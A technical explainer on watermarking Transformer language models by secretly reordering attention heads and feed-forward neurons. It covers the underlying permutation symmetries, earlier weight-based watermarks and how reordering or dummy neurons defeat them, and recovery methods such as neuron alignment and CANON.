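# Watermarking a Transformer by reordering its attention heads and feed-forward neurons

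## Why a Transformer can be reordered without changing its output

A digital watermark is information about an object, hidden in the object itself. Film studios put a different watermark in each copy they hand out, so if a film leaks, they can work out whose copy it was (Fernandez, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, 2025). The weights of a neural network, its millions or billions of learned numbers, can also carry a watermark. The difficulty is making the copies of a network differ without making any of them perform worse.

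A Transformer, the kind of network behind today's large language models, stores many of its parts in an arbitrary order. The owner can reorder the attention heads and feed-forward neurons, rearrange the neighbouring matrices to match, and get a different file that computes the same function. This takes no training. If every recipient gets a copy in a different secret order, the order serves as a watermark that identifies the recipient.

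### Tracing a leaked copy

*Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) describes a model owner, Alice, who distributes her model to many users, each called Bob. Alice puts a different signature, the user identifier, in the weights of each Bob's copy so that she can trace a copy that later turns up in a public forum or that she obtains through legal channels. By then Bob may have trained the model further, stored it at lower precision, or deliberately tried to destroy the signature. In *Robust and Efficient Watermarking of Large Language Models Using Error Correction Codes*, Luan, Wei and colleagues specify that a recipient can inspect and edit every weight in his copy and may know how the scheme works, but has neither the original, unmarked model nor the owner's secrets.

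Tracing a copy to its user requires a different mark in each copy, while proving ownership can rely on the same mark in all of them. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) considers how a recipient might falsely claim ownership of the whole model, either by adding his own mark to his copy or by working backwards from it to a fake "original". The paper answers that the real owner can produce both an unmarked original and a copy with only one mark in it, which the challenger can't.

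To read a white-box watermark, the owner needs access to the suspect model's weights or internal activations. A black-box watermark appears in the model's answers, so she can check for it through a remote interface. Detection is blind if it needs only the suspect weights, and non-blind if it also needs the original ones. A watermark made only by reordering must be white-box, because reordering doesn't change the model's answers. Detection in both the Fernandez and the Luan schemes is non-blind, because the owner works out the order by comparing the suspect weights with the original ones.

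### The feed-forward block

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and an embedding matrix $E$ turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers. That vector then passes through a long stack of blocks, attention and feed-forward in turn. Each block computes something from a normalised version of the vector and adds the result back on. The running total is the residual stream, and its $d$ coordinates also go by the name of the embedding dimension. Writing $x$ for the stream as a row vector, one layer is

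$$h = x + \mathrm{Att}(\mathrm{Norm}(x)), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = h + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{Norm}(h)).$$

After the last layer, one more normalisation and an output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ turn the stream into logits, one score for every token that could come next.

The feed-forward block is the easiest place to see the symmetry. In its plain form it is

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sigma(xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2,$$

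where $W_1$ has $d$ rows and $d_{\text{ff}}$ columns, $W_2$ has $d_{\text{ff}}$ rows and $d$ columns, and $\sigma$ acts on each number separately. A common choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The vector in the middle has $d_{\text{ff}}$ entries, one per neuron. Neuron $i$ consists of column $i$ of $W_1$ (its input weights $w_i$), entry $i$ of $b_1$, and row $i$ of $W_2$ (its output weights $v_i$). Multiplying out gives

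$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = b_2 + \sum_{i=1}^{d_{\text{ff}}} \sigma(x \cdot w_i + b_{1,i})\, v_i .$$

The feed-forward block's output is a sum with one term per neuron, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. So if the owner reorders the columns of $W_1$, the entries of $b_1$ and the rows of $W_2$ in the same way, the block computes the same output.

The same proof in matrices is useful later. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and satisfies $PP^\top = I$. Because $\sigma$ treats every entry alike, $\sigma(zP) = \sigma(z)P$. Replacing $W_1$ by $W_1P$, $b_1$ by $b_1P$ and $W_2$ by $P^\top W_2$ gives

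$$\sigma(xW_1P + b_1P)\,P^\top W_2 = \sigma(xW_1 + b_1)\,PP^\top W_2 = \sigma(xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 .$$

A block with three neurons shows it in numbers. Take the input $(1, 2)$, ReLU, no biases, and a single output number. The neurons have input weights $(1,0)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(0,1)$ and output weights $3$, $5$ and $-1$:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 5 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

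Before ReLU the three neurons have the values $1$, $-1$ and $2$, and after it $1$, $0$ and $2$. The output is $3\cdot 1 + 5 \cdot 0 - 1 \cdot 2 = 1$. Now put the third neuron first, followed by the first and the second:

$$W_1' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2' = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 3 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The activations are now $2$, $1$ and $0$, and the output is $-1 \cdot 2 + 3 \cdot 1 + 5 \cdot 0 = 1$. If the owner had reordered the columns of $W_1$ but not the rows of $W_2$, the output would have been $3 \cdot 2 + 5 \cdot 1 - 1 \cdot 0 = 11$.

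*Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) treats all versions of a block that differ only in this way as one equivalence class. Luan and colleagues print $b_2$ in the bias rule, but the neuron order must act on $b_1$, because $b_1$ has $d_{\text{ff}}$ entries and $b_2$ has $d$.

Many current models, including the Llama family, use a gated block with three matrices instead of two:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \big(\sigma(xW_{\text{gate}}) \circ xW_{\text{up}}\big)\,W_{\text{down}},$$

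where $\circ$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A neuron now consists of a gate column, an up column and a down row, and all three have to move together. Suppose two neurons have gate activations $2$ and $0$, up values $3$ and $7$, and down weights of $1$. The output is $2\cdot3 + 0\cdot7 = 6$. If the owner swaps the gate columns alone, each gate multiplies the other neuron's up value and the output becomes $0\cdot3 + 2\cdot7 = 14$.

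### Whole attention heads

Attention is the step in which information passes between tokens. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the normalised vectors of all the tokens so far. An attention block has $h$ heads, and head $i$ has four matrices: $W_{Q,i}$, $W_{K,i}$ and $W_{V,i}$ produce queries, keys and values of $d_k$ numbers each, and $W_{O,i}$ maps the result back to $d$ numbers. The block computes

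$$\mathrm{Att}(X) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XW_{Q,i}\,(XW_{K,i})^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) XW_{V,i}\,W_{O,i}.$$

The product of queries and keys scores how relevant each token is to each other token, and softmax turns every row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. (A language model also masks out later tokens. The mask is the same for every head, so it makes no difference here.)

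*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) proves the head symmetry from this formula in one line, since permuting the heads only reorders the terms of the sum. Software usually stores the heads side by side in four large matrices, so reordering the heads moves the columns of $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ in blocks of $d_k$, and the rows of $W_O$ in the same blocks. *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications* allows reordering within a head and reordering whole heads, but not reordering across heads, because each head applies softmax to its own scores and moving a query column into another head would change the scores of both.

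Grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head, restricts how the heads can be reordered. Suppose there are $h_k$ key heads, each shared by $g$ query heads. The software pairs them by position, so the first $g$ query heads use the first key head, the next $g$ use the second, and so on. Luan and colleagues worked out which orders preserve this pairing, which the 2023 scheme had not covered. Groups can change places as long as each key and value head moves with its group, and the query heads within a group can be in any order. With six query heads and two key heads, one permissible order is 4, 6, 5, 2, 3, 1, which swaps the groups and reorders the heads within each. The order 4, 2, 5, 6, 3, 1 would break the model, because head 2 would score its queries against keys meant for heads 4, 5 and 6. Only 72 of the 720 orders of six heads are permissible.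 In the file, $W_K$ and $W_V$ follow the order of the groups. $W_Q$ and the rows of $W_O$ follow the order of the query heads, because each query head has its own output.

### Dimensions inside a head, and rotary encoding

Within one head, a score is a dot product $q \cdot k = \sum_c q_c k_c$ over $d_k$ coordinates. The order of the terms doesn't affect the sum, so the owner can permute the columns of $W_{Q,i}$ and $W_{K,i}$ in the same way without changing any score. Under grouped-query attention, the owner must use the same permutation for a shared key head and all the query heads in its group.

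Unfortunately for anyone hoping to hide a mark there, most of today's models use rotary position encoding, which rules this out. A Transformer needs some way to represent where each token stands in the text. Older designs add position information to the vectors before the first layer, which does not touch the dot product. Rotary encoding instead groups the coordinates of every query and key into pairs and rotates each pair, as if it were a point in the plane, by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair $i$ has its own speed $\theta_i$, fast for the first pairs and very slow for the last. The score between a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ becomes

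$$q\,R\,k^\top,$$

where $R$ has $2\times2$ rotation matrices down its diagonal, with angles $(n-m)\theta_i$, and zeros elsewhere.

Moving a coordinate from one pair to another changes the score because the coordinate is then matched with a different one and rotates at a different speed. Moving a whole pair keeps its two coordinates together but still changes their speed. The speeds could be reordered too, but as Luan and colleagues point out, they are not part of the weights, and the heads often share one set of them.

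Luan and colleagues also prove exactly which transformations remain possible. If an invertible matrix $M$ acts on the queries and its inverse transpose acts on the keys, the score becomes $qMRM^{-1}k^\top$, which equals the old score for every $q$ and $k$ only if $MR = RM$. If $M$ is divided into $2\times2$ blocks $M_{ij}$, this condition becomes $M_{ij}R_j = R_iM_{ij}$. For $i \neq j$, the rotations $R_i$ and $R_j$ have different angles and no eigenvalue in common (at a distance of one token, all the angles lie between zero and one radian), so $M_{ij}$ must be zero. For $i = j$, the block must commute with a rotation of the plane, so it must be a rotation times a number. $M$ can therefore only rotate and scale each pair separately. The only permutation of this form is the identity, since even swapping the two members of a pair is a reflection.

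Rotary encoding acts only on queries and keys, so the restriction does not apply to the value side of the head. The columns of $W_{V,i}$ and the rows of $W_{O,i}$ can still be put in any order, as long as both use the same one. Neither Fernandez and colleagues nor Luan and colleagues list the value side among the places to permute.

### The residual stream

Each reordering so far has stayed inside a single block. The coordinates of the residual stream can also change order, but every block adds to the same stream, so the whole model has to use the same order.

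Replacing the embedding $E$ with $EP$, where $P$ is a permutation matrix, reorders the coordinates of the residual stream, so it starts as $xP$ instead of $x$. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm divides by their root mean square. None of these quantities depends on order, so normalisation gives the same values in the new order if we permute its learned gains, and any offsets, to match. We also permute the rows of every matrix that takes the stream as input, which turns $W$ into $P^\top W$. Since $xP\,P^\top W = xW$, the inside of each block works with the same numbers as before. Finally, we permute the columns of the matrices whose results are added to the stream, $W_O$ and $W_2$, together with $b_2$. Each block then adds its original contribution in the new order, so the stream stays equal to $xP$ from layer to layer. At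 the end, $P^\top W_{\text{out}}$ undoes the permutation and gives the same logits as the original model.

Leaving one small vector out of the reordering is enough to change the model's output. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) reports a check that added biases to the outputs of the first layer of TinyLlama, a small open model. The change of coordinates preserved the logits only when it was applied to those biases as well.

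Luan and colleagues use the term "slot" for a place where the owner can choose an order. For a Llama-type model, their slots are the neurons of each feed-forward block, the heads of each attention block, and the residual stream.

### Transformations that change the numbers themselves

A permutation moves weights without changing their values, while other function-preserving transformations do change them. An owner can use these other transformations to embed a watermark, and a recipient can use them to disturb one.

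Take scaling first. The normalisation step ends by multiplying each coordinate by a learned gain. If someone doubles the third gain (and the third offset, in LayerNorm) and halves the third row of every matrix that takes the result as input, the factors cancel. For an attention block that means $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ together. In general, for a vector $\alpha$ of positive factors,

$$(\mathrm{Norm}(x) \circ \alpha)\,\mathrm{diag}(1/\alpha)\,W = \mathrm{Norm}(x)\,W .$$

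A gated neuron contributes $\sigma(x\cdot g)\,(x \cdot u)\,v$, where $g$, $u$ and $v$ are its gate, up and down weights, so multiplying $u$ by some $c > 0$ and dividing $v$ by $c$ doesn't change its output. Scaling $g$ instead of $u$ works only if $\sigma(cz) = c\,\sigma(z)$, which holds for ReLU and similar functions but not for the smooth functions that most gated models use. In a plain ReLU block, multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by $c$ and dividing its output weights by $c$ also leaves the output unchanged. In the three-neuron example, the third neuron still contributes $-2$ when its input weights change from $(0,1)$ to $(0,2)$ and its output weight changes from $-1$ to $-\tfrac12$.

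Inside attention there is much more freedom. Replace $W_{Q,i}$ by $W_{Q,i}M$ and $W_{K,i}$ by $W_{K,i}(M^{-1})^\top$, and every score stays the same, since

$$(qM)\big(k(M^{-1})^\top\big)^\top = q\,MM^{-1}k^\top = q\,k^\top .$$

Similarly, the value and output matrices can be replaced with $W_{V,i}N$ and $N^{-1}W_{O,i}$ without changing the output. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that the attention output determines only the product $W_VW_O$, not the two factors separately. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains that $M$ and $N$ can be chosen for each head, in addition to the order of the heads. Reordering inside a head is the case in which $M$ or $N$ is a permutation matrix.

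Two conditions apply in current models. Under rotary encoding, $M$ must be one of the pairwise rotate-and-stretch matrices above. Guo and colleagues combine permutations, scalings and invertible matrices in a single set of formulas but leave this condition out. Their query–key step as printed would therefore change the output of a model such as Llama 3, one of the three they test on. Under grouped-query attention, all the query heads in a group share one value head, so they must also share one $N$. *GaugeQuant* (2026) makes this point for rotations.

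If the model uses RMSNorm, the residual stream can be rotated or reflected as well as reordered. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that any orthogonal matrix $Q$ (one with $QQ^\top = I$) can be applied to it without changing the model's output. The rules are the same as for a permutation, with $Q$ in place of $P$, and the proof differs only in the normalisation step. RMSNorm without gains only rescales a vector by its length, which $Q$ leaves unchanged, so applying $Q$ before or after RMSNorm gives the same result.

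Rotating a vector before applying the gains gives a different result from rotating it afterwards, so someone who wants to rotate has to multiply the gains into the next matrices first. For example, the vector $(3,4)$ has length 5. Dividing by the length gives $(0.6, 0.8)$, and applying gains of 2 and 1 gives $(1.2, 0.8)$. A quarter turn then gives $(-0.8, 1.2)$, whereas turning before applying the gains gives $(-1.6, 0.6)$. Permutations avoid this problem because the gains can move along with their coordinates. Sign flips avoid it too, which is why *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* counts permutations with sign flips as the symmetry of an RMSNorm model that keeps its gains in place.

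LayerNorm allows fewer transformations than RMSNorm because it also subtracts the mean. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction of the all-ones vector. A general rotation moves that direction and a sign flip changes the mean, so both fail on an unmodified LayerNorm model. They work if the model is first rewritten to use RMSNorm. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by the fixed matrix $I - \tfrac1d\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, which can be folded into the embedding and every matrix that adds to the residual stream. Folding LayerNorm's gains and offsets into the matrices that follow it then leaves only RMSNorm. *SliceGPT* does this for compression, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses the same rewriting to align separately trained models.

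The middle of a feed-forward block can't be freely rotated. Rotating a vector before applying ReLU generally gives a different result from rotating it afterward, so changing the weights alone can't compensate for a general rotation there. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates large language models so that they still work well when stored at 4 bits, but at this point it has to add an operation that runs every time the model does. The neurons can still be reordered and, where the activation function allows it, individually rescaled.

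All these transformations multiply weight matrices on the left or right by invertible matrices, and Fernandez and colleagues note that several can be applied in succession. *SliceGPT* and *QuaRot* use rotations for reasons unrelated to watermarking, so a leaked copy could well be rotated simply because somebody wanted to run it on a smaller machine.

### Why the outputs still differ a little

These symmetries are all mathematically exact, but computers store weights and intermediate results with limited precision, commonly 16 bits in large language models. Fernandez and colleagues give this as the reason their marked models did not always predict the same next token as the original, though the differences they measured were small. *QuaRot* likewise claims unchanged output only "assuming sufficient precision".

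Scalings, rotations and invertible matrices change the values of the weights, and each new value has to be rounded to the nearest number that 16 bits can represent.

A pure permutation keeps every stored weight at its exact value, so any difference in output has to come from the arithmetic. When each addition is rounded, the result depends on the order of the additions. The standard 16-bit format can represent only even whole numbers between 2048 and 4096. Starting from 2048 and adding 1 twice gives 2048, since each addition rounds back down, but adding the two ones first and then 2048 gives 2050. Reordering the neurons or heads changes the order of sums like these. Hardware often keeps the running total at higher precision, which shrinks the effect but doesn't remove it. The resulting error in the logits is tiny, and it changes the predicted token only when the two leading candidates were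 almost tied. In generated text, one such change is enough to alter the rest of the passage.

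## Earlier marks in weight values, and how reordering defeats them

The first watermarks for neural networks were stored in the values of the weights. An owner trained a message into one layer and later read it back from known positions in that layer's matrix. Anyone who has the model file can reorder the network's neurons without changing its output, which moves the values away from the positions the owner reads.

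### A message trained into one layer

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, describe what they believe to be the first watermark for a deep neural network, and many later white-box schemes build on it. They use a convolutional network, a kind common in image recognition. A layer takes in $D$ channels, each a grid of numbers, and has $L$ filters. Each filter has an $S \times S$ grid of weights for every incoming channel and produces one outgoing channel, much as a neuron in a feed-forward block produces one number.

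The owner picks a layer and averages its weights over the filters:

$$\overline{W}_{ijk} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} W_{ijkl},$$

where $i$ and $j$ give the position in the grid and $k$ the incoming channel. Written out in a row, these averages form a vector $w$ of $M = S^2D$ numbers. She also draws a secret matrix $X$ with $M$ columns and one row for each of the $T$ bits of the message. To read bit $j$ she multiplies row $j$ with $w$ and looks at the sign:

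$$b_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_i X_{ji}w_i \ge 0, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Detection is blind, since she needs only the suspect weights, $X$ and the choice of layer.

In an ordinary network these signs come out at random, so the owner has to train the network until they match her message. She adds a penalty $E_R$ to the usual training cost $E_0$:

$$E = E_0 + \lambda E_R, \qquad E_R = -\sum_{j=1}^{T}\big(b_j\log y_j + (1-b_j)\log(1-y_j)\big).$$

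Here the sigmoid function maps the $j$-th projection, $\sum_i X_{ji}w_i$, to a value $y_j$ between 0 and 1. If the bit should be 1 and the projection is strongly positive, $y_j$ is close to 1 and the penalty is almost zero. If the projection is negative, the penalty grows and training adjusts the weights to raise the projection. $X$ stays fixed during training. Large networks have many sets of weights that do their task about equally well, and the penalty steers training towards one that also contains the message.

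In the main experiment, Uchida and colleagues put 256 bits into a layer with 576 averaged weights. The network, which sorted small photographs into ten classes, had an error of 7.97% with the mark and 8.04% without it. They drew the entries of $X$ at random, which spreads every bit over all the weights. Storing each bit in a single averaged weight, or in the difference between two, gave slightly higher errors and visibly changed the distribution of the weights. They also tried writing the message into a finished network without training it further on its task. The weakest setting that stored every bit correctly raised the error to 10.57%.

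Such a mark is usually measured by its bit error rate, the share of message bits that are read incorrectly. A rate of zero is a perfect reading, and chance gives about 0.5, close to the 0.531 measured on the unmarked network. The marked network's rate was still zero after further training, and after the smallest 65% of the layer's weights were set to zero. When the smallest 80% were set to zero, two of the 256 bits were wrong. After a second mark of the same length was added, 30.9% of the first mark's bits were wrong in the smallest of three layers and 0.4% in the largest.

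Uchida and colleagues also suggest fine-tuning a separately marked copy for each recipient, so that the owner can trace each copy. This takes one training run per recipient.

### What the averaging protects

The order of the filters in a layer is arbitrary, so Uchida and colleagues average over them. For example, a layer with three incoming channels might have two $1\times1$ filters with weights $(3,-1,0)$ and $(1,-3,2)$. Their average is $w = (2,-2,1)$. If one row of $X$ is $(1,-1,-1)$, the projection is $2+2-1 = 3$ and the bit is 1. Swapping the two filters does not change the average, so the bit is still 1.

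Suppose someone swaps two filters in the previous layer. This swaps the first two incoming channels, so the weights that apply to them must be swapped too. The filters become $(-1,3,0)$ and $(-3,1,2)$, their average becomes $(-2,2,1)$, and the projection is $-2-2-1=-5$. The bit has flipped, though the network computes the same function. After a thorough shuffle of many channels, the new projections have little to do with the old ones, so about half the bits should be wrong. *Find the Lady* (De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues, 2023) lists Uchida's scheme among those that fail in this way, even though the mark is still in the file.

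Averaging over the incoming channels as well would remove the weakness, but it would leave only $S^2$ averaged weights to carry the message, one for each grid position, or nine for a $3 \times 3$ filter. Uchida and colleagues found that when a mark had more bits than there were averaged weights, it became hard to embed or made the network less accurate.

A Transformer would have the same problem. If the owner marks $W_1$ in a feed-forward block and averages over the neurons, the $d$ averages are in the order of the residual stream's dimensions, which a recipient can change throughout the model. If she marks $W_2$ and averages over its $d$ outputs, the averages are in the order of the neurons, which the recipient can also change.

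### Variants, forged keys and overwritten marks

Later schemes changed where the mark sits and how the owner hides it. *DeepSigns* (Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar, 2019) puts it in the activations. *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking* (Sangeeth, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSigns constrains the distribution of activations during training, and that the owner then reads the mark from the activations that chosen inputs produce. *RIGA* (Wang and Kerschbaum, 2019) keeps the mark in the weights but trains the model against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell marked weights from unmarked ones, so that the mark leaves little statistical trace. Greedy residuals (Liu, Weng and Zhu, 2021) puts the mark in the weights that matter most to the model and needs no separate secret key.

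Uchida's scheme also lets a thief fabricate evidence of ownership. In the small layer above, a thief can read a 0 from $w = (2,-2,1)$ by picking the row $(-1,1,0)$, which gives $-4$. Repeating this for every bit produces a key for any message without changing the model. Yao, Song and Jin (2025), in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, call this forging and distinguish it from overwriting, in which the thief trains his own mark into the same weights until the owner's mark is gone.

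NeuralMark computes the message from the key with a cryptographic hash function, $b = \mathcal{H}(X)$, so a forger can't choose the two separately. Any change to the key changes the message unpredictably, so the forger can't work towards a match by small adjustments either. If all $n$ bits must match, a random key succeeds with probability $2^{-n}$.

The hashed message also determines which weights hold the mark. The owner repeats the message along the list of weights, keeps the weights that line up with a 1, and then filters those weights the same way. Yao and colleagues illustrate this with 16 weights, the owner's message 1010 and the thief's message 0110. After one round, the owner and the thief each have eight weights, four of which they share. After the second round, each has four and they share none, so the thief's training mostly changes weights that the owner doesn't use. The owner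 then averages neighbouring weights in the filtered list, which makes the mark less sensitive to fine-tuning and pruning, and embeds the message with a penalty like Uchida's.

Yao and colleagues test this on 13 convolutional and Transformer architectures. Their threat model covers forging, overwriting, fine-tuning and pruning, but not reordering, which would probably do more harm here than in Uchida's scheme. The filter picks weights by their position in the list without first averaging over neurons, so even reordering the marked layer's own neurons would make the owner read the wrong weights.

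### Two attacks on white-box marks

*Cracking White-Box DNN Watermarks via Invariant Neuron Transforms* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues at Fudan University, 2023) shows that white-box watermarks are highly vulnerable to transformations that preserve a network's function. The paper uses permutation and rescaling, and attributes the weakness to the marks' reliance on features of individual neurons, which these operations change.

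Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, go further and change the size of the network. They add dummy neurons that leave the output unchanged for every input. Some dummies are inactive, some cancel one another out, and others split the contribution of one original neuron between them. These additions change the dimensions of the weight matrices, so the owner's key may no longer fit the layer. The attack also rescales and shuffles neurons to make the dummies harder to spot.

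Yan and colleagues tested nine published schemes. White-box marks at the time were placed in the weights, placed in the activations, or based on "passports", secret inputs that set the parameters of special normalisation layers. After the attack, verification of all nine was no better than chance, and the models worked as well as before. The attacker needed no training, no data and no knowledge of the watermark. By contrast, fine-tuning and distillation need computing time and usually data, and pruning enough weights to remove a white-box mark spoils the model.

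The owner can look for dummy neurons and remove them with an algorithm from Yan and colleagues, but the mark became readable again only when she also had the original watermarked model. Reordering alone is harder to notice than dummy neurons because it doesn't change the file's dimensions or the value of any weight.

### Restoring the original order

One defense against reordering is to restore the neurons' original order before reading the mark. An owner who still has a copy of the marked model can use it as a guide. De Sousa Trias and colleagues first tried methods that don't require a copy, but most of them failed.

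Sorting neurons by the size of their weights can undo an attacker's reordering, but only if the ranking stays the same when the weights change slightly. In the image network tested, the sizes in one layer differed by as little as $10^{-5}$, and storing the weights at lower precision was enough to mix up the ranking. A second method identified neurons by their responses to a single input, trained to draw a different response from each one. After only 1% more training of the network, this method put just 10% of the neurons back in the right place. Training a separate input for each neuron was robust, but the stored inputs took up more space than the network itself.

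*Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment* (2021) used trigger inputs to reveal the order of the neurons, together with clustering and an error-correcting code, and reports that this works against permutation. De Sousa Trias and colleagues object that a trigger method of this kind never restored every neuron's position and was tested only on the first layers.

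Their own method compares weights directly. For each neuron $i$ of the original layer, with weights $w_i$, they look for the suspect neuron $\tilde w_k$ that points most nearly in the same direction:

$$\text{match}(i) = \arg\max_k \frac{w_i\cdot\tilde w_k}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert\tilde w_k\rVert}.$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Suppose the original neurons have weights $(1,0)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(0,1)$, and a reordered and slightly retrained copy contains a neuron with $(0.1, 0.9)$. Its similarities to the three are 0.11, $-0.62$ and 0.99, so it is the third neuron.

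The owner has to restore the original order one layer at a time, starting from the input. After restoring one layer, she rearranges the next layer's incoming weights to match, because she can't compare that layer's neurons with the originals until she does.

Trained networks contain a lot of redundancy, so it isn't obvious that neurons differ enough for this. De Sousa Trias and colleagues found two neurons whose outputs had a cosine similarity of 1 on the inputs they examined, but whose weights had a similarity of $-0.02$. The activation function had removed the difference from the outputs. After fine-tuning for 2% as many epochs as the original training, the method returned every neuron in that layer to its original position. They also tested it under added noise, pruning and reduced precision, on five datasets and nine architectures in all.

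The formula has two limits. It matches each original neuron independently, so two of them can be matched to the same suspect neuron. A linear assignment would prevent this by pairing the two sets one to one with the highest total similarity. Cosine similarity also stays the same when a neuron is multiplied by a positive factor. This helps locate a neuron that has been rescaled, but De Sousa Trias and colleagues point out that someone can tamper with a model this way without changing the similarity, and they propose a countermeasure.

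The larger cost is that detection is no longer blind, since the owner now needs the original weights as well as her secret matrix.

### CANON and its 100%

Jiang, Yu and colleagues tried to avoid that drawback in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (2026). Their program, CANON, removes dummy channels from an attacked network and restores a compact standard layout.

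CANON starts by running a fixed set of probe inputs through the network. For every channel it records on which probes the channel is active, and how strongly. Channels with the same on–off pattern become candidates for merging, and the program keeps only those whose activations stay in proportion across the probes. If channel $j$ is always $\alpha_j$ times a chosen representative, the whole group has the same effect on the next layer as the representative alone with the outgoing weights

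$$w' = \sum_j \alpha_j w_j .$$

If one channel is always twice as active as another, and a later layer gives the less active channel weight 5 and the more active one weight $-1$, the less active channel alone with weight $5 - 2 = 3$ produces the same result. If the weights are instead 4 and $-2$, their contributions cancel and both channels can be removed.

A channel often feeds several later layers, which helps the owner because an attacker who wants to leave the output unchanged must make the extra channels cancel or add up correctly in every one. CANON therefore deletes a group only if its combined weight is close to zero in all of these layers, and after a merge it rewrites all the layers together. If the network adds two branches, their channels must line up, so a change to one branch requires a matching change to the other, but branches that it concatenates can each have their own layout.

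Jiang and colleagues tested nine schemes, including Uchida's, *DeepSigns*, *RIGA* and greedy residuals, on four convolutional architectures. Most runs used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and they repeated the tests for one architecture on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs. The attacks combined dummy channels with reordering and rescaling. They report 100% recovery in every case, with no loss of accuracy. When the program was run on clean models, it did not change their structure. A run typically took about ten seconds, and most took well under a minute.

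However, the 100% depends on a comparison with the owner's original model. Jiang and colleagues count a recovery as successful if the weights in the marked layers match the original ones, allowing for a different order and positive scaling. They also report results for applying the ordinary reading procedure to the recovered weights without first aligning them to the original. The table gives these results for ResNet-18, one of the four architectures, after the attacker had added inactive channels equal to 20% of the original number. A score of 1 is a perfect reading and about 0.5 is chance.

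| Scheme | Before the attack | Recovered, attack with reordering and scaling | Recovered, attack without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Greedy residuals | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| DeepSigns | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| RIGA | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

CANON can remove dummy channels without the original, but most schemes' marks stay unreadable if the attacker has also reordered and rescaled the network. Across the four architectures, eight of the nine schemes scored between 0.33 and 0.61 in this setting. *RIGA* was the exception, at 0.90 or more, and Jiang and colleagues don't explain why. They attribute the low scores mainly to reordering and scaling, and regard the comparison with the original as the real test, since an owner who can inspect the weights will typically have a clean reference. That is reasonable, but it means that their result agrees with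 Yan and colleagues' earlier finding that the original is needed. An owner who can show that the suspect weights match her own file number for number also hardly needs the message, because the match already shows where the model came from and, if she kept each recipient's separately marked copy, which recipient's copy it was.

The tests don't include training the model further after the attack, and such training would make the matches less exact. They don't cover Transformers either. CANON can't carry a change of layout through attention or LayerNorm, which it treats as barriers because both mix channels. In a Transformer, a normalisation step comes before every attention and feed-forward block, so CANON can't trace a reordering of the residual stream through the model. It also can't recover the order of the heads inside attention. The neurons of a plain feed-forward block have no such barrier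 between their input and output weights, so the probing idea might work there, but Jiang and colleagues didn't try it.

### From obstacle to message

To read a value-based mark after a reordering, the owner must first match each neuron in the suspect model to its original. De Sousa Trias and colleagues record these matches as a permutation matrix for each layer and use it only to undo the reordering. But the matrix also records the full order of the neurons. If the owner gave each recipient a copy with a different order, she could tell from the matrix whose copy she has. Even ten neurons have 3,628,800 possible orders. Reordering doesn't change what the model computes, so the order can carry the message while the weights keep their values.

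## The 2023 scheme: an identifier stored in the order of heads and neurons

Fernandez and colleagues built a complete scheme on this idea and presented it in 2024 at ICASSP, a signal-processing conference. Alice, the model's owner, marks each copy by reordering the attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer. She reads the mark in a leaked copy by comparing its weights with those of her original.

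### Writing the identifier

A single feed-forward block of LLaMA-7B, the model in most of the experiments, has 11,008 neurons. Alice could put them in any of 11,008! orders, which is too many to search for the one she used. So for each slot, she draws $2^k$ orders at random, numbers them, and uses only those. These lists form her secret codebook. Choosing one of $2^k$ orders records $k$ bits, so a model with $m$ slots can hold an identifier of $m$ chunks with $k$ bits each.

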